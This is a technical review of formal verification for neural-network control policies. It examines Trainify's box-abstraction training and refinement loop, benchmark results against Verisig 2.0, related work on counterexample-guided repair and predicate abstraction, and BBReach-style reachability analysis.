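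If the abstraction merges states that differ only in velocity, even the finest grid is not enough. The next position is $p + v$, so a car that starts at rest is in the same place after one step, and the merged starting node has an arrow to itself.

Jin and colleagues nevertheless report that they verified AF(p > 0.45) for both of their mountain car networks. They don't give the starting interval widths or the number of refinement rounds. If their program follows the printed equations, either the velocity intervals were at most 0.004 wide from the start or the program also splits velocity. The main mountain car grid in the 2021 paper, with velocity intervals of $10^{-6}$, would have been fine enough. The proof must also have used the full, unmerged graph, which is plausible because they introduce merging for high-dimensional systems and the mountain car has only two dimensions.

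### Why Trainify skips the test for spurious counterexamples

Trainify splits every failing box without checking whether a real car could cause the failure. Jin and colleagues explain that this check would require knowing which starting state leads to the failing box, but the abstraction gives only the starting box that contains that state.

A counterexample can still be tested despite this difficulty. Along a given path of boxes, every action is a known constant, so checking whether some starting state follows the path involves only the dynamics and not the network. This should be manageable for a few steps, but a mountain car run takes more than a hundred, and proving that no starting state follows a path that long could be very hard. Showing that a counterexample is real is often easier. The program could simulate many starting states, and a single run that breaks the rule would be enough.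 If none of the runs broke it, the counterexample might still be real.

Skipping the test cannot cause a false proof, because every new graph still covers all real runs, but it does add rounds of training and verification. For the smaller mountain car network and the AF formula, an average round took 306 seconds of training and 27 seconds of verification. Jin and colleagues accept the extra rounds and argue that the added refinement also makes the controllers perform better. Smaller boxes allow finer control, but the paper has no experiment comparing the loop with and without the test.

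Trainify also cannot report that a requirement is impossible to meet, a limitation the paper does not discuss. A car at position 0.128 with velocity 0.017 will break the speed rule near position 0.2 whatever the controller does. If that state were among the starting states, every controller would fail, and Trainify would keep splitting abstract states and retraining. A test that identified the violation as real could at least alert the designer.

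### Does the loop have to end?

Trainify is not guaranteed to find a safe controller, even when one exists. The guarantee for classic CEGAR depends on a finite system that stays the same. Trainify can halve its boxes indefinitely, and all boxes share the same network weights, so retraining to improve one action can change others, and a box that passed in one round may fail in the next. Jin and colleagues do not claim that the loop always ends, though it did in all 16 combinations of network and property that they report.

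The closest theoretical results concern *counterexample-guided repair*, which changes a network's weights until it satisfies a specification. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study a procedure that alternates between two problems. A verifier searches for the input that violates the specification most. An optimiser then finds weights that perform as well as possible while satisfying the specification on every counterexample found so far. Whether this must end depends on the model and on the verifier:

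| What the procedure repairs | Must it end? |
|---|---|
| Linear models, with a linear specification | Yes |
| A single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, with a linear specification | Yes |
| Neural networks with a bounded set of inputs | Unknown |
| Neural networks with an unbounded set of inputs | No |
| Any model, if the verifier may return any counterexample | No |

For linear models, the proof uses the fact that a linear function on a polytope is lowest at a corner, so the worst violation is always at one of finitely many corners. Once the optimiser has a constraint for a corner, that corner cannot be a counterexample again. In a larger network, the worst violation can be anywhere inside the input set, and it can move whenever the weights change.

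Boetius and colleagues use a small example to show why the choice of counterexample matters. The model has one weight $\theta$ and outputs $\theta - x$ for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1. The output must never be negative, and the optimiser keeps $|\theta|$ as small as possible. It starts with $\theta = 0$. A verifier that finds the worst violation returns $x = 1$, the optimiser sets $\theta = 1$, and the repair is finished. But a verifier that stops at the first violation it finds might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each time, the optimiser raises $\theta$ just enough to fix the latest counterexample. The weight never gets past 1/2, so the procedure runs forever.

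This may be rare in practice. When Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for digit recognition and aircraft control, stopping at any violation was usually faster than searching for the worst one, even though it often took more rounds.

The theorems of Boetius and colleagues don't settle whether Trainify always ends. Trainify resembles the unsolved case in that its states are bounded and the model checker doesn't rank failing boxes by how badly they fail. However, the theorems concern requirements on the network's output for a single input, while Trainify's requirements concern whole runs of the closed loop. Their optimiser must also satisfy every earlier counterexample, while Trainify keeps the smaller boxes but doesn't constrain what the controller does in them.

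Forgetting old counterexamples can cause an endless loop in reinforcement learning too. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes repairing a controller using a second network, the safety critic, which predicts how safe a run from a given state will be. The method alternates between updating the critic to recognise counterexamples and updating the controller so that the critic predicts safe runs. If the critic trains only on the current controller's failures, it may stop recognising those of the original controller. The controller can then return to its original weights and restart the cycle. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping old unsafe runs in the critic's training data, though they have not tested the algorithm experimentally. Trainify might similarly return to an old mistake, on smaller boxes.

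### Keeping the policy fixed

The uncertainty about retraining disappears if the controller stays the same and only the abstraction changes. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) applies CEGAR in this way to already trained neural policies that choose among discrete actions. The states consist of bounded integers, and an action can have several possible outcomes.

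*Policy predicate abstraction* replaces boxes with *predicates*, which are yes-or-no conditions such as $x = 7$ or $x \le y$. All states that give the same answers form one abstract state. The graph has an arrow from abstract state $A$ to abstract state $B$ only if, in some state in $A$, the policy chooses an action that leads to $B$. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced the method with predicates written by hand. The 2023 version starts with no predicates and adds them when it finds spurious counterexamples.

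When the graph contains a path to an unsafe state, the tool first uses a solver to check whether the actions on the path could lead from a real starting state to an unsafe one, ignoring the policy's choices. If they could not, the path is spurious and the tool adds predicates to rule it out. If they could, the solver returns a concrete run, and the tool then evaluates the policy at each state along it. If the policy chooses every action in the run, the violation is real and the search ends.

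The policy may instead choose a different action at some state $s$ from the one the abstract path requires. That path exists because the policy chooses the required action at another state, $s_w$, in the same abstract state. *Witness splitting* separates the two states. For example, if $x$ is 3 in $s$ and 5 in $s_w$, the tool adds the predicate $x < 5$.

The test examines only one concrete run, so it may reject a path that the system could follow from a different starting state. An exact test would need a formula with a copy of the network for every step, which soon takes too much computation. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the procedure still ends with the right answer. Each refinement separates at least two concrete states that were previously grouped together, and there are finitely many states. Trying one candidate starting state at a time also avoids the problem that Jin and colleagues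 describe, because the tool never has to identify the correct one in advance.

Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 policies for stacking blocks, solving sliding-tile puzzles and transporting packages, with a 12-hour limit for each policy. The networks had two hidden layers of up to 64 neurons. Witness splitting proved 14 policies safe, found real violations in six and ran out of time on seven. The proofs took between nine seconds and nearly 12 hours. A general-purpose model checker, nuXmv, found violations in the same six policies but proved none safe.

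If the method finds the controller unsafe, the designer needs a new one, which it does not provide. Vinzent and colleagues say the method could in principle also handle continuous states, but their proof that it terminates would no longer apply because it relies on a finite number of states.

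## What did the first experiments prove, and what did the controllers lose in performance?

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six small control tasks. For each task, they also used the same algorithm, hidden layers and number of training episodes to train conventional controllers, which read the exact state. Trainify's loop ended with a proof on every task, and on most tasks its controllers earned about as much reward as the conventional ones. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from training on boxes, because the comparison changes several things at once.

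### Six tasks and nine requirements

Three of the tasks come from Gym, a collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. The other three are common test problems for verification tools.

| Task | Aim | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Drive to the top of the right-hand hill | The car always gets past position 0.45. Its velocity is above 0.02 whenever it is within 0.05 of position 0.2. |
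| Pendulum | Swing up and stay upright | The angle always stays within 90° of upright. |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | For $n$ steps, the cart stays within 2.4 of the centre and the pole within 0.21 radians (12°) of upright. |
| B1 | Steer two variables into a target region | The system always reaches the target. Both variables always stay between −1.5 and 1.5. |
| B2 | Steer two variables into a target region | The system always reaches the target. Both variables stay between −1.5 and 1.5, at least until it does. |
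| Tora | Bring a cart on a spring to rest by rotating an arm inside it | For $n$ steps, two of the variables stay between −1.5 and 1.5. |

Some of these requirements are weaker than the task's goal. A pendulum that starts hanging down breaks the 90-degree rule immediately, so a proof of that rule can only cover keeping the pendulum up, not swinging it up. The Tora requirement would allow the cart to oscillate forever. Jin and colleagues don't give the value of $n$ for CartPole and Tora, so it is unclear how long those two guarantees last.

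Mountain car, B1, B2 and Tora each have a smaller and a larger network, while the pendulum and CartPole have one each. Pairing each network with each requirement for its task gives 16 cases.

### What Trainify and Verisig 2.0 could prove

Trainify verified all 16 cases. Its graph check works only for controllers with one action per box, so Jin and colleagues checked the conventional controllers with Verisig 2.0, the reachability tool based on Taylor models. Verisig verified eight cases, returned "unknown" for two and did not support the other six. In the table, a 2 × 16 network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and Trainify's times are averages per round of its loop.

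| Task | Network | Requirement | Trainify's check | Verisig 2.0 on the conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 × 16 | Reaches goal | 26.8 s | 45.5 s |
| Mountain car | 2 × 16 | Speed rule | 5.9 s | Not supported |
| Mountain car | 2 × 200 | Reaches goal | 29.1 s | 3,709 s |
| Mountain car | 2 × 200 | Speed rule | 7.1 s | Not supported |
| Pendulum | 3 × 128 | Angle | 1.2 s | Not supported |
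| CartPole | 3 × 64 | Stays balanced | 3,266 s | Not supported |
| B1 | 2 × 20 | Reaches target | 89.0 s | 4.6 s |
| B1 | 2 × 20 | Stays in range | 5.3 s | 4.6 s |
| B1 | 2 × 100 | Reaches target | 66 s | 28.2 s |
| B1 | 2 × 100 | Stays in range | 3.8 s | 28.2 s |
| B2 | 2 × 20 | Reaches target | 1.2 s | Unknown, 4.8 s |
| B2 | 2 × 20 | Stays in range | 1.3 s | Not supported |
| B2 | 2 × 100 | Reaches target | 1.3 s | Unknown, 55.3 s |
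| B2 | 2 × 100 | Stays in range | 1.7 s | Not supported |
| Tora | 3 × 100 | Stays in range | 1,132 s | 1,271 s |
| Tora | 3 × 200 | Stays in range | 1,242 s | 6,829 s |

Jin and colleagues attribute the two "unknown" results for the conventional B2 controllers to over-approximation. The set of states Verisig computed overlapped the target but also extended beyond it. However, their own simulations found real violations in both cases, 27 with the smaller network and 23 with the larger one. Since these controllers sometimes missed the target, no sound verifier could have proved that they always reach it.

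The simulations also showed 12 violations by the conventional CartPole controller, but none in the other 13 conventional cases and none by any Trainify controller. Jin and colleagues don't state how many runs they simulated, so these counts can't be converted into failure rates.

The six unsupported cases are weak evidence about either training method. For the pendulum and CartPole, the obstacle is more likely the activation function than the form of the requirement. Verisig proved B1's range requirement, which has the same form as the pendulum's, and Tora's requirement, which has the same form as CartPole's. But the pendulum and CartPole networks use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, and Verisig 2.0's Taylor polynomials need a smooth function. Other verifiers can handle ReLU networks.

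It is also unclear whether a single Trainify controller satisfied both requirements for its task. For the smaller mountain car network, Jin and colleagues report an average training time of 306 seconds per round for the goal requirement and 302 seconds for the speed rule. If one run of the loop had checked both requirements, the two times should be the same. They may therefore have run the loop once per requirement, which would produce a separate controller for each requirement, although the loop as they describe it checks both at once.

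### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison of 16 proofs against eight involves different controllers and different verifiers, so it does not isolate the benefit of training on boxes. Trainify's graph check might do better than Verisig on any controller that chooses one action per box, however it was trained.

Jin and colleagues did not compare Trainify's controllers with conventional ones rounded after training, for instance by applying the controller's action at the centre of each box to the whole box. Trainify's check would work unchanged on these rounded controllers. If they passed as often as Trainify's own, training on boxes would add little. They might fail more often, because a conventional network was never trained to choose an action that suits a whole box.

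Trainify also had more attempts, since its loop continues until every check passes. The loop ended in all 16 cases, which is a real result because nothing guarantees that it will end. The conventional controllers apparently got one training run each. A fairer test would give the conventional method the same total time and let it train a new controller, or adjust the reward, whenever Verisig failed to verify the current one.

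The starting states could also matter. A narrow set of starting states makes a proof much easier because fewer boxes are reachable. Jin and colleagues don't list the starting sets for the 16 cases. In the 2021 paper, they let the mountain car start anywhere between −0.5001 and −0.5, a range 1/300 as wide as in Verisig 2.0's own mountain car test.

### Is it faster?

Of the eight cases that both tools verified, Trainify verified five faster than Verisig and three more slowly. Its biggest lead was with the larger mountain car network, where it took 29.1 seconds and Verisig took 3,709. It was furthest behind with the smaller B1 network, where it took 89.0 seconds to prove that the system reaches its target and Verisig took 4.6.

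Network size explains much of this. Going from 16 to 200 neurons per layer multiplied Verisig's time on mountain car by about 80, while Trainify's rose by 9 per cent. On Tora, doubling the layer width made Verisig five times slower and Trainify 10 per cent slower. One would expect this if Trainify runs the network only once per box. Its time depends mainly on the number of reachable boxes, so CartPole took 54 minutes per check despite its small network.

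Training takes longer on boxes because the program has to look up the box at every step. Jin and colleagues describe the extra time as slight. It was between 2 and 5 per cent per round for mountain car, but a round for Tora took 402 seconds instead of 217 with the smaller network and 495 instead of 239 with the larger. In four of the B1 and B2 cases, a round was faster with Trainify than with conventional training. Averaged over all 16 cases, a round took about 220 seconds with Trainify and 170 with conventional training.

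These are times per round, and Jin and colleagues don't report how many rounds the loop needed, so Trainify could easily be slower overall. For the larger Tora network, one round of training and checking takes 1,737 seconds, while conventional training followed by Verisig takes 7,068. Trainify is therefore faster if it finishes within four rounds and slower if it needs five or more. For the smaller mountain car network and the goal requirement, one round takes 333 seconds and the conventional method takes 343, so a second round would make Trainify slower.

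### How much reward did the controllers earn?

Jin and colleagues ran each controller for 100 test episodes and averaged the total reward. The reward does not depend on which requirement is checked, so there are ten comparisons, one per network. Trainify's controllers earned more reward in four, the same in four and less in two.

On mountain car, the Trainify controllers scored −112 against −116 with the smaller network and −110 against −111 with the larger one. The reward is −1 per step, so the smaller Trainify controller reached the hilltop about four steps sooner than its counterpart. Trainify's pendulum controller scored −131 against −133, and its larger B1 controller scored −117 against −118. The smaller B1 controllers tied at −120, both CartPole controllers scored 500, and all four Tora controllers scored 50. Trainify did worse on B2, scoring −29 against −26 with the smaller network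 and −27 against −24 with the larger.

Jin and colleagues attribute the differences to floating-point errors. This seems unlikely for B2, where the loss is about 12 per cent, because floating-point errors usually appear around the sixteenth digit. Random variation between training runs is a more plausible explanation. Two runs of the same algorithm can produce noticeably different controllers if they start from different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and the exploration. The 100 test episodes average over variation in the starting states, but they all use the same trained controller. The researchers don't report the number of training seeds, and their description suggests that they trained one controller of each kind. If so, a difference of one to four points could be reversed in a second experiment.

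The Trainify controllers may also have earned less reward on B2 because they met the requirement. They always reached the target, while the conventional controllers sometimes missed it. On CartPole, both controllers averaged a reward of 500, yet the conventional one broke the requirement 12 times in the simulations for the safety comparison. A controller can earn a high average reward and still fail on rare runs, so maximising that average need not satisfy a rule about every run.

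Larger networks received slightly higher rewards than smaller ones on mountain car, B1 and B2, whichever training method Jin and colleagues used. Trainify can use larger networks to get this gain because network size barely affects its verification time.

### What happened with coarser and finer grids

The 2021 paper gives more direct evidence of how box size affects reward. Jin and colleagues trained controllers on three uniform grids for each of four tasks: pendulum, mountain car, CartPole and a platoon of four cars that should drive close together without colliding. They trained each controller ten times and measured its performance during training as the average reward over five episodes.

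For the pendulum, widening all intervals from 0.001 to 0.01 made almost no difference. For mountain car and CartPole, finer grids gave better controllers. The mountain car grids differ enormously in size. The coarse one has intervals of 0.01 in position and 0.001 in velocity, which makes about 25,000 boxes. The intermediate one has 250,000, and the fine one has 25 billion. The platoon's results fluctuated too much for a clear ranking, because every collision brings a large negative reward. (The printed width for its coarse grid, $20^{-2}$ or 0.0025, is finer than the 0.01 of the intermediate grid, so it is probably a misprint.)

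Jin and colleagues plot the mean rewards for the three grids without confidence intervals, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. A second experiment compares the fine grids with conventional training and includes them. The reward curves had similar shapes on all four tasks. On mountain car and the platoon, the controllers trained on boxes lagged during training but caught up by the end.

CartPole shows that a grid fine enough for good control can still be too coarse for a proof. With intervals of 0.01 in all four dimensions, the controller earned much less reward than the conventional one. Narrowing only the angle intervals to 0.001 recovered most of the lost reward, but the check found boxes that violate the requirement that the pole stay within $\pi/15$ radians (12 degrees) of upright. Two finer grids also failed. On the finest grid, with intervals of 0.001 in every dimension, the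 search reached its limit of one million boxes before finding either a violation or a proof.

Jin and colleagues then relaxed the angle limit from about 0.21 to 0.22 radians, or by roughly 0.6 degrees. The two middle grids now passed, the coarser after 793 seconds and the finer after 456. The coarser grid reached 510,000 boxes and the finer one only 350,000. This may be because finer boxes give tighter successor sets, so the graph spreads less. But each grid also had its own trained controller, and the finer grid's controller may have kept the pole steadier. The grid that had been good enough for reward still failed, and the finest one again ran into the limit.

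This problem gave Jin and colleagues a reason to refine only where a check fails, as Trainify does. The 2021 program visited 1.3 million boxes and took 1,154 seconds to prove that the mountain car reaches its goal. At the same speed, Trainify would visit about 30,000 boxes in its 27 seconds, but this is only a rough guide because the two experiments used different goal positions and model checkers. For CartPole and the platoon, the 2021 program stopped at a limit of ten million boxes after about four and six hours, respectively. It had found no violations, but it had not proved either controller safe.

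### How sharing a box costs reward

A controller can lose reward when states that need different actions are in the same box. In the mountain car task, dividing the velocity range from −0.07 to 0.07 into seven equal intervals leaves one from −0.01 to 0.01. Near the valley floor, a car gains speed fastest if the engine pushes in the direction it is already rolling, but this interval contains cars rolling both ways. If the controller pushes right at full throttle, the engine slows a car rolling left at 0.005 by 0.0015, whereas pushing left would have sped it up by 0.0015. Splitting the interval at zero removes the conflict. Later controllers in this line of work reduce such losses by letting the action vary linearly within a box.

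When states in the same box need different actions, the action the controller learns depends on how often each state is visited in training. Suppose a box contains two states. From the first, going right eventually earns 10 and left earns 0. From the second, going right earns 0 and left earns 6. A controller that could distinguish the states would average 8 if it visited both equally often. With one shared box, training estimates 5 for right and 3 for left, so the controller goes right and averages 5. If four-fifths of the visits were to the second state, the estimates would be 2 and 4.8, and the controller would go left. Changing the action also changes which states the system visits next, so the estimates can keep shifting during training.

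The controllers also lose performance because the boxes lack the *Markov* property, which DQN's standard theory assumes. What happens next depends on where the car is within its box, not just on which box it is in. A car moving at 0.02 per step needs ten steps to cross a box that is 0.2 wide. The network receives the same input at each of those steps, although the car is about to leave the box only at the last one. Previous inputs could be used to estimate how far the car has got, but the controller does not store them.

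Abel's dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (posted online in 2022), illustrates the problem with a grid of cells representing a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. Someone walking to the exit only needs to know how far along the hallway they are, so merging the cells in one row doesn't harm the best policy. But the merged state alone isn't enough to predict which cell a step forward will lead to, because that depends on the column. Abel concludes that a model of the merged states is bound to be wrong but may still be useful for finding a good policy.

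Grouping states into boxes can hurt performance even if all states in each box share the same best action. DQN estimates an action's value partly from its estimate for the next box. Suppose that states $y$ and $z$ are in the same box and share the same best action, but $y$ is worth 10 and $z$ is worth 1. From state $x$, one action leads to $y$, and another pays an immediate reward of 1 and leads to $z$. The first action is better, at 10 against 2, but DQN assigns $y$ and $z$ the same estimated value, so the second action looks better by 1. The controller picks it and loses 8.

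The assumption behind the 2021 paper, that neighbouring states usually need the same action, ensures that a good controller on boxes exists, but training may not find it. Abel similarly notes in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that being able to represent a good policy is necessary but not sufficient for learning it.

### A bound on the loss

Some theorems bound how much reward a controller can lose by using an abstraction. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, considered problems with finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. They discounted later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is below 1.

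Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Group the states so that for any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in one group, and for every action,

$$|Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon.$$

Now build a smaller problem whose states are the groups, using weighted averages of the original rewards and transition probabilities, and let $\pi$ be its optimal policy. If $V^*(s)$ is the best total reward that any policy can achieve from $s$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is what $\pi$ achieves in the original problem, then

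$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most $0.02/0.01 = 2$. No policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, so the loss is at most a fifth of the maximum. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the bound is 200 while the maximum is 100, so it guarantees nothing. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 1 per cent of the maximum with this $\gamma$, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at most 0.00005.

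This bound does not settle the question for a continuous system like the mountain car, because it assumes finitely many states and requires grouping states with similar $Q^*$, whereas a grid groups states with similar positions and velocities. Smaller boxes would guarantee a smaller $\varepsilon$ if $Q^*$ changed by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, but on the mountain car $Q^*$ can jump. At full throttle, the engine is stronger than the slope only beyond position 0.309. A car that gets past this point reaches the goal, while a car that stalls just before it rolls back and needs another swing, which takes dozens of steps. On the way up, two such cars can have arbitrarily similar positions and velocities, so some box can contain both however fine the grid is.

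Abel and colleagues also prove a bound for groups of states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, which are easier to check than $Q^*$, but this bound is even less useful here. The mountain car is deterministic, so if two states in a box move to different boxes, their transition probabilities differ by 1, the largest possible difference. The bound also grows with the number of original states, so it becomes infinite for a continuous system. The dissertation's version grows with the number of groups instead, but would still be very large for a grid of 25,000 boxes.

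Both bounds apply to the optimal policy of the smaller problem, which training may not find. The averages that define the smaller problem use fixed weights for the states in each group, but a controller encounters those states in proportions that change during training. A neural network trained by gradient descent may also stop at a policy that is not optimal. The theorems make it plausible that a controller trained on suitable boxes loses little reward, but they don't show how small the mountain car's boxes must be.

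### Do boxes make controllers more robust to noise?

Jin and colleagues expected training on boxes to help controllers perform well under small disturbances, because a controller takes the same action as long as the state stays in its box. They tested this by adding normally distributed noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, to every dimension of the state. They ran each controller 20 times at each of 200 noise levels. On mountain car, $\sigma$ increases by 0.0005 per level, up to about 0.1.

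Reward fell for all controllers as the noise grew. It fell more slowly for Trainify's controllers than for the conventional ones when the noise stayed within what Jin and colleagues call a reasonably small range. They also report that larger boxes made controllers more robust, but they give no numbers.

Wider boxes tolerate more noise. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval. The noise pushes it out of the interval about 8 per cent of the time if $\sigma$ is a tenth of the interval's width, and 63 per cent of the time if $\sigma$ equals the width. The chance of leaving the box rises with the number of dimensions, because a change of interval in any of them is enough. In four dimensions, noise of a tenth of the width in each leads to a different box about 28 per cent of the time. The controller then takes the action for that box, which may be quite different.

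This explanation probably holds only at the lowest noise levels on mountain car. The proof that the car reaches its goal from rest needs a starting box with a velocity interval at most 0.004 wide. The noise reaches $\sigma = 0.004$ at the eighth of the 200 levels, and by then most perturbed velocities from such an interval fall outside it. If Trainify's controllers kept their advantage well beyond that level, there must be another cause, such as smoother behaviour learned from coarse inputs or a lucky training run.

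Refinement also reduces how much noise the controller can absorb, because Trainify uses smaller boxes where a check has failed, which is often where a wrong action is most dangerous. Conventional controllers tolerate some noise too. A DQN controller chooses from a short list of actions, so it takes the same action throughout large regions, and a small disturbance can change its action only near the borders of those regions.

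The noise test measures reward, so it does not show that the safety requirements still hold. The 2021 method can account for disturbances in its proofs by widening each successor interval before drawing the graph's arrows. Jin and colleagues proved both mountain car requirements for disturbances of up to 0.0001 in position per step, ten times the width of a box. The number of reachable boxes tripled to 3.9 million, and each check took a little over an hour. These proofs cover disturbances to the car's motion but not errors in its sensors. If a faulty reading falls in a neighbouring box, the controller may take an action that the graph does not include for the car's true position.

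## How can reachable states be computed without analysing the network?

Each step in Trainify's graph starts from whole boxes, even if the system can reach only one corner of each. Tian and colleagues addressed this with BBReach, short for "black-box reachability", which tracks the part of each box that the system can reach. BBReach uses reachability analysis instead of model checking, and the designer fixes the boxes before training starts. Tian and colleagues first posted the work in 2022 and presented it at a verification conference in London in January 2024.

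### The abstraction layer

The controller is an ordinary network with one extra layer at the front. For each state variable $x_i$, with lowest value $L_i$ and interval width $d_i$, the layer computes the two ends of the interval that contains it:

$$l_i = L_i + d_i \left\lfloor \frac{x_i - L_i}{d_i} \right\rfloor, \qquad u_i = l_i + d_i.$$

With $L_i = 0$ and $d_i = 10$, inputs of 12 and 18 both become the pair (10, 20).

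The rounding step does not interfere with gradient descent here, because no trainable weights come before it. If there were any, gradient descent could not normally train them, because the step's output either stays the same or jumps as its input changes.

BBReach keeps its uniform grid from start to finish, so it doesn't need a search tree like Trainify's.

### One step of the computation

BBReach starts from the set of possible starting states and repeats four operations:

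1. Split the current set along the box boundaries, so that each piece lies in a single box.
2. Run the network once for each box that contains a piece, and record the action.
3. For each piece, compute a set that contains every state the dynamics can lead to under that action.
4. Merge pieces that have ended up in the same box, and start again.

One example is a car following another car. Let $p$ be the gap between them in metres and $v$ the rate at which the gap changes, so $v$ is negative when the cars are getting closer. The controller chooses a relative acceleration $a$ once per second and holds it until the next decision. After one second the gap is $p + v + a/2$ and its rate of change is $v + a$. Kresse and colleagues use the same equations in a cruise-control benchmark, with different numbers.

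Suppose the boxes are 10 m wide in $p$ and 2 m/s wide in $v$, with boundaries at multiples of those widths. The current set has gaps from 18 to 22 m and velocities from −3 to −1 m/s. It crosses the boundaries at $p = 20$ and $v = -2$, so it splits into four pieces, each in a different box. The actions in the table are made up but sensible, with harder braking when the gap is small and closing fast.

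| Piece | Action | Gap after one second | Velocity after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[18, 20] \times [-3, -2]$ | 1.5 | 15.75 to 18.75 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| $[18, 20] \times [-2, -1]$ | 0.5 | 16.25 to 19.25 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| $[20, 22] \times [-3, -2]$ | 1 | 17.5 to 20.5 | −2 to −1 |
| $[20, 22] \times [-2, -1]$ | 0 | 18 to 21 | −2 to −1 |

The last two results cross the boundary at $p = 20$ again, so the next step begins with six pieces. They lie in only two boxes, and the program has already queried the network for both.

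Zhang describes a simpler version, which takes the union of all the abstract states the system can reach as the reachable set. In the example, this would replace the six pieces with two full boxes, one of which includes a state where the car is only 10 m away and closing at 2 m/s. The controller's action in that box is 0.5, so the smallest possible gap a second later would be 8.25 m. Starting from the six pieces gives a smallest gap of 14.5 m, which a real car can reach.

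### Why the pieces have to be merged

In two dimensions, a piece that straddles one boundary in each dimension splits into four. If every piece split this way at every step, ten steps would turn one piece into more than a million. Many of them would overlap, as they do in the example, so the program would repeatedly propagate nearly the same states.

If the program merges pieces so that each box holds at most one, the number of pieces can't exceed the number of boxes, however long the run. The cruise-control controllers that Kresse and colleagues trained have 81 thresholds in each of two dimensions, which divide the state space into 82 × 82 = 6,724 boxes. A step therefore never has to handle more than 6,724 pieces, and the system usually visits far fewer boxes than that.

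Their program merges all the pieces in a box into the smallest rectangle that contains them. They describe this scheme as more aggressive than the one in the original BBReach. In the example, four of the six pieces lie in the box with gaps from 10 to 20 and velocities from −2 to 0. They merge into a rectangle with gaps from 15.75 to 20 and velocities from −2 to −0.5, which covers about a quarter more area than the pieces do.

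The extra area includes a car at 15.75 m closing at 2 m/s. None of the pieces contains this state, because the cars in them closing at 2 m/s are all at least 17.5 m away. One second later, the smallest gap in the merged set is 14 m, compared with 14.5 m without merging. If the requirement were a gap of at least 14.2 m, the merged computation would report a violation that cannot occur.

Kresse and colleagues deal with such false alarms by going back one step. Their program records which pieces contributed to each merged rectangle. When a rectangle fails the safety check, the program propagates only those pieces again, this time without merging. If the violation disappears, merging caused it, and the program never again merges in that box at that time step. Trainify omits the test for spurious counterexamples. This version of the test takes less computation, but it catches only errors that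 come from merging, not those from enclosing the dynamics in boxes.

Finer boxes also reduce the error, because pieces in different boxes stay separate. With position intervals of 2.5 m and the same actions, a boundary at 17.5 m would separate the nearest cars from those closing at 2 m/s. The program would then keep three rectangles instead of two, and the lowest gap would return to 14.5 m. However, having more boxes means more network queries and more pieces to propagate. Box size affects Trainify more strongly, because its computed set consists of whole boxes.

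Most of this work can run in parallel, because once the actions are known, every step except merging handles each piece independently. Kresse and colleagues propagate the pieces on a graphics processor, which can apply the same formula to many pieces at once. Another option is to split the starting set into parts and compute the reachable states from each part separately. The union of the results still covers every run. Pieces from different parts never merge, which avoids some error but can mean computing the same states twice.

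### What happens between two decisions

Trainify's graph leaves out the states between decisions, so it can miss a collision. Suppose a car is 1 m behind another, closing at 5 m/s, and brakes with a relative acceleration of 10 m/s². At the next decision, one second later, the gap is $1 - 5 + 5 = 1$ m again, so both states look safe. But after half a second the gap would be $1 - 2.5 + 1.25 = -0.25$ m, which means the cars have already collided.

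A continuous-time analysis therefore needs two sets for each piece. The first contains the possible states at the end of the control period, and the next step starts from it. The second, called a *tube*, contains every state the system passes through during the period, and is needed to verify that the whole period is safe.

For the two cars, the tube is easy to compute. If the lowest gap in a piece is $\underline p$ and the lowest velocity is $\underline v$, no car in the piece can be closer at time $\tau$ than

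$$\underline p + \underline v\,\tau + \tfrac{1}{2} a \tau^2.$$

This is a quadratic, so its minimum is at the start of the period, at the end, or at $\tau = -\underline v / a$ if that time falls within the period. The calculation is simple because all cars in the piece have the same $a$.

Other dynamics have no such formula. The program by Kresse and colleagues divides the control period into ten segments and bounds the motion in each. If a segment appears to touch the unsafe set, the program repeats the calculation with 100 segments before counting this as a failure. The original BBReach uses Ariadne, a library for computing reachable sets of hybrid systems, for the propagation.

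### How can a black-box method be sound?

BBReach's queries amount to a proof because the abstraction layer gives the network the same input for every state in a box, so one query determines the network's output for all of them. Querying a system as a black box is normally only a way of testing it, and a finite number of tests can't rule out that the network behaves differently at an untested input.

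The rest of the soundness argument works as it does for Trainify's graph, with pieces in place of whole boxes. The first pieces cover all starting states, and the bounds on the dynamics contain every successor of the states in a piece. Splitting a set loses no states and merging can only add them, so the pieces at each later step cover every state the real system can be in. If the tubes avoid the unsafe set, no real run can enter it during the steps computed.

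The argument doesn't rely on the network's weights, layers or activation functions, so Zhang presents the method as independent of the network's size and architecture. The method also works without a neural network, and Kresse and colleagues apply it to controllers that run as circuits of Boolean lookup tables.

The proof does depend on the dynamics, so a missed maximum or a bound rounded the wrong way would invalidate it, as it would for Trainify. Kresse and colleagues use interval arithmetic for the states at the end of each period, and either check that their floating-point operations are exact or widen the results to allow for the error.

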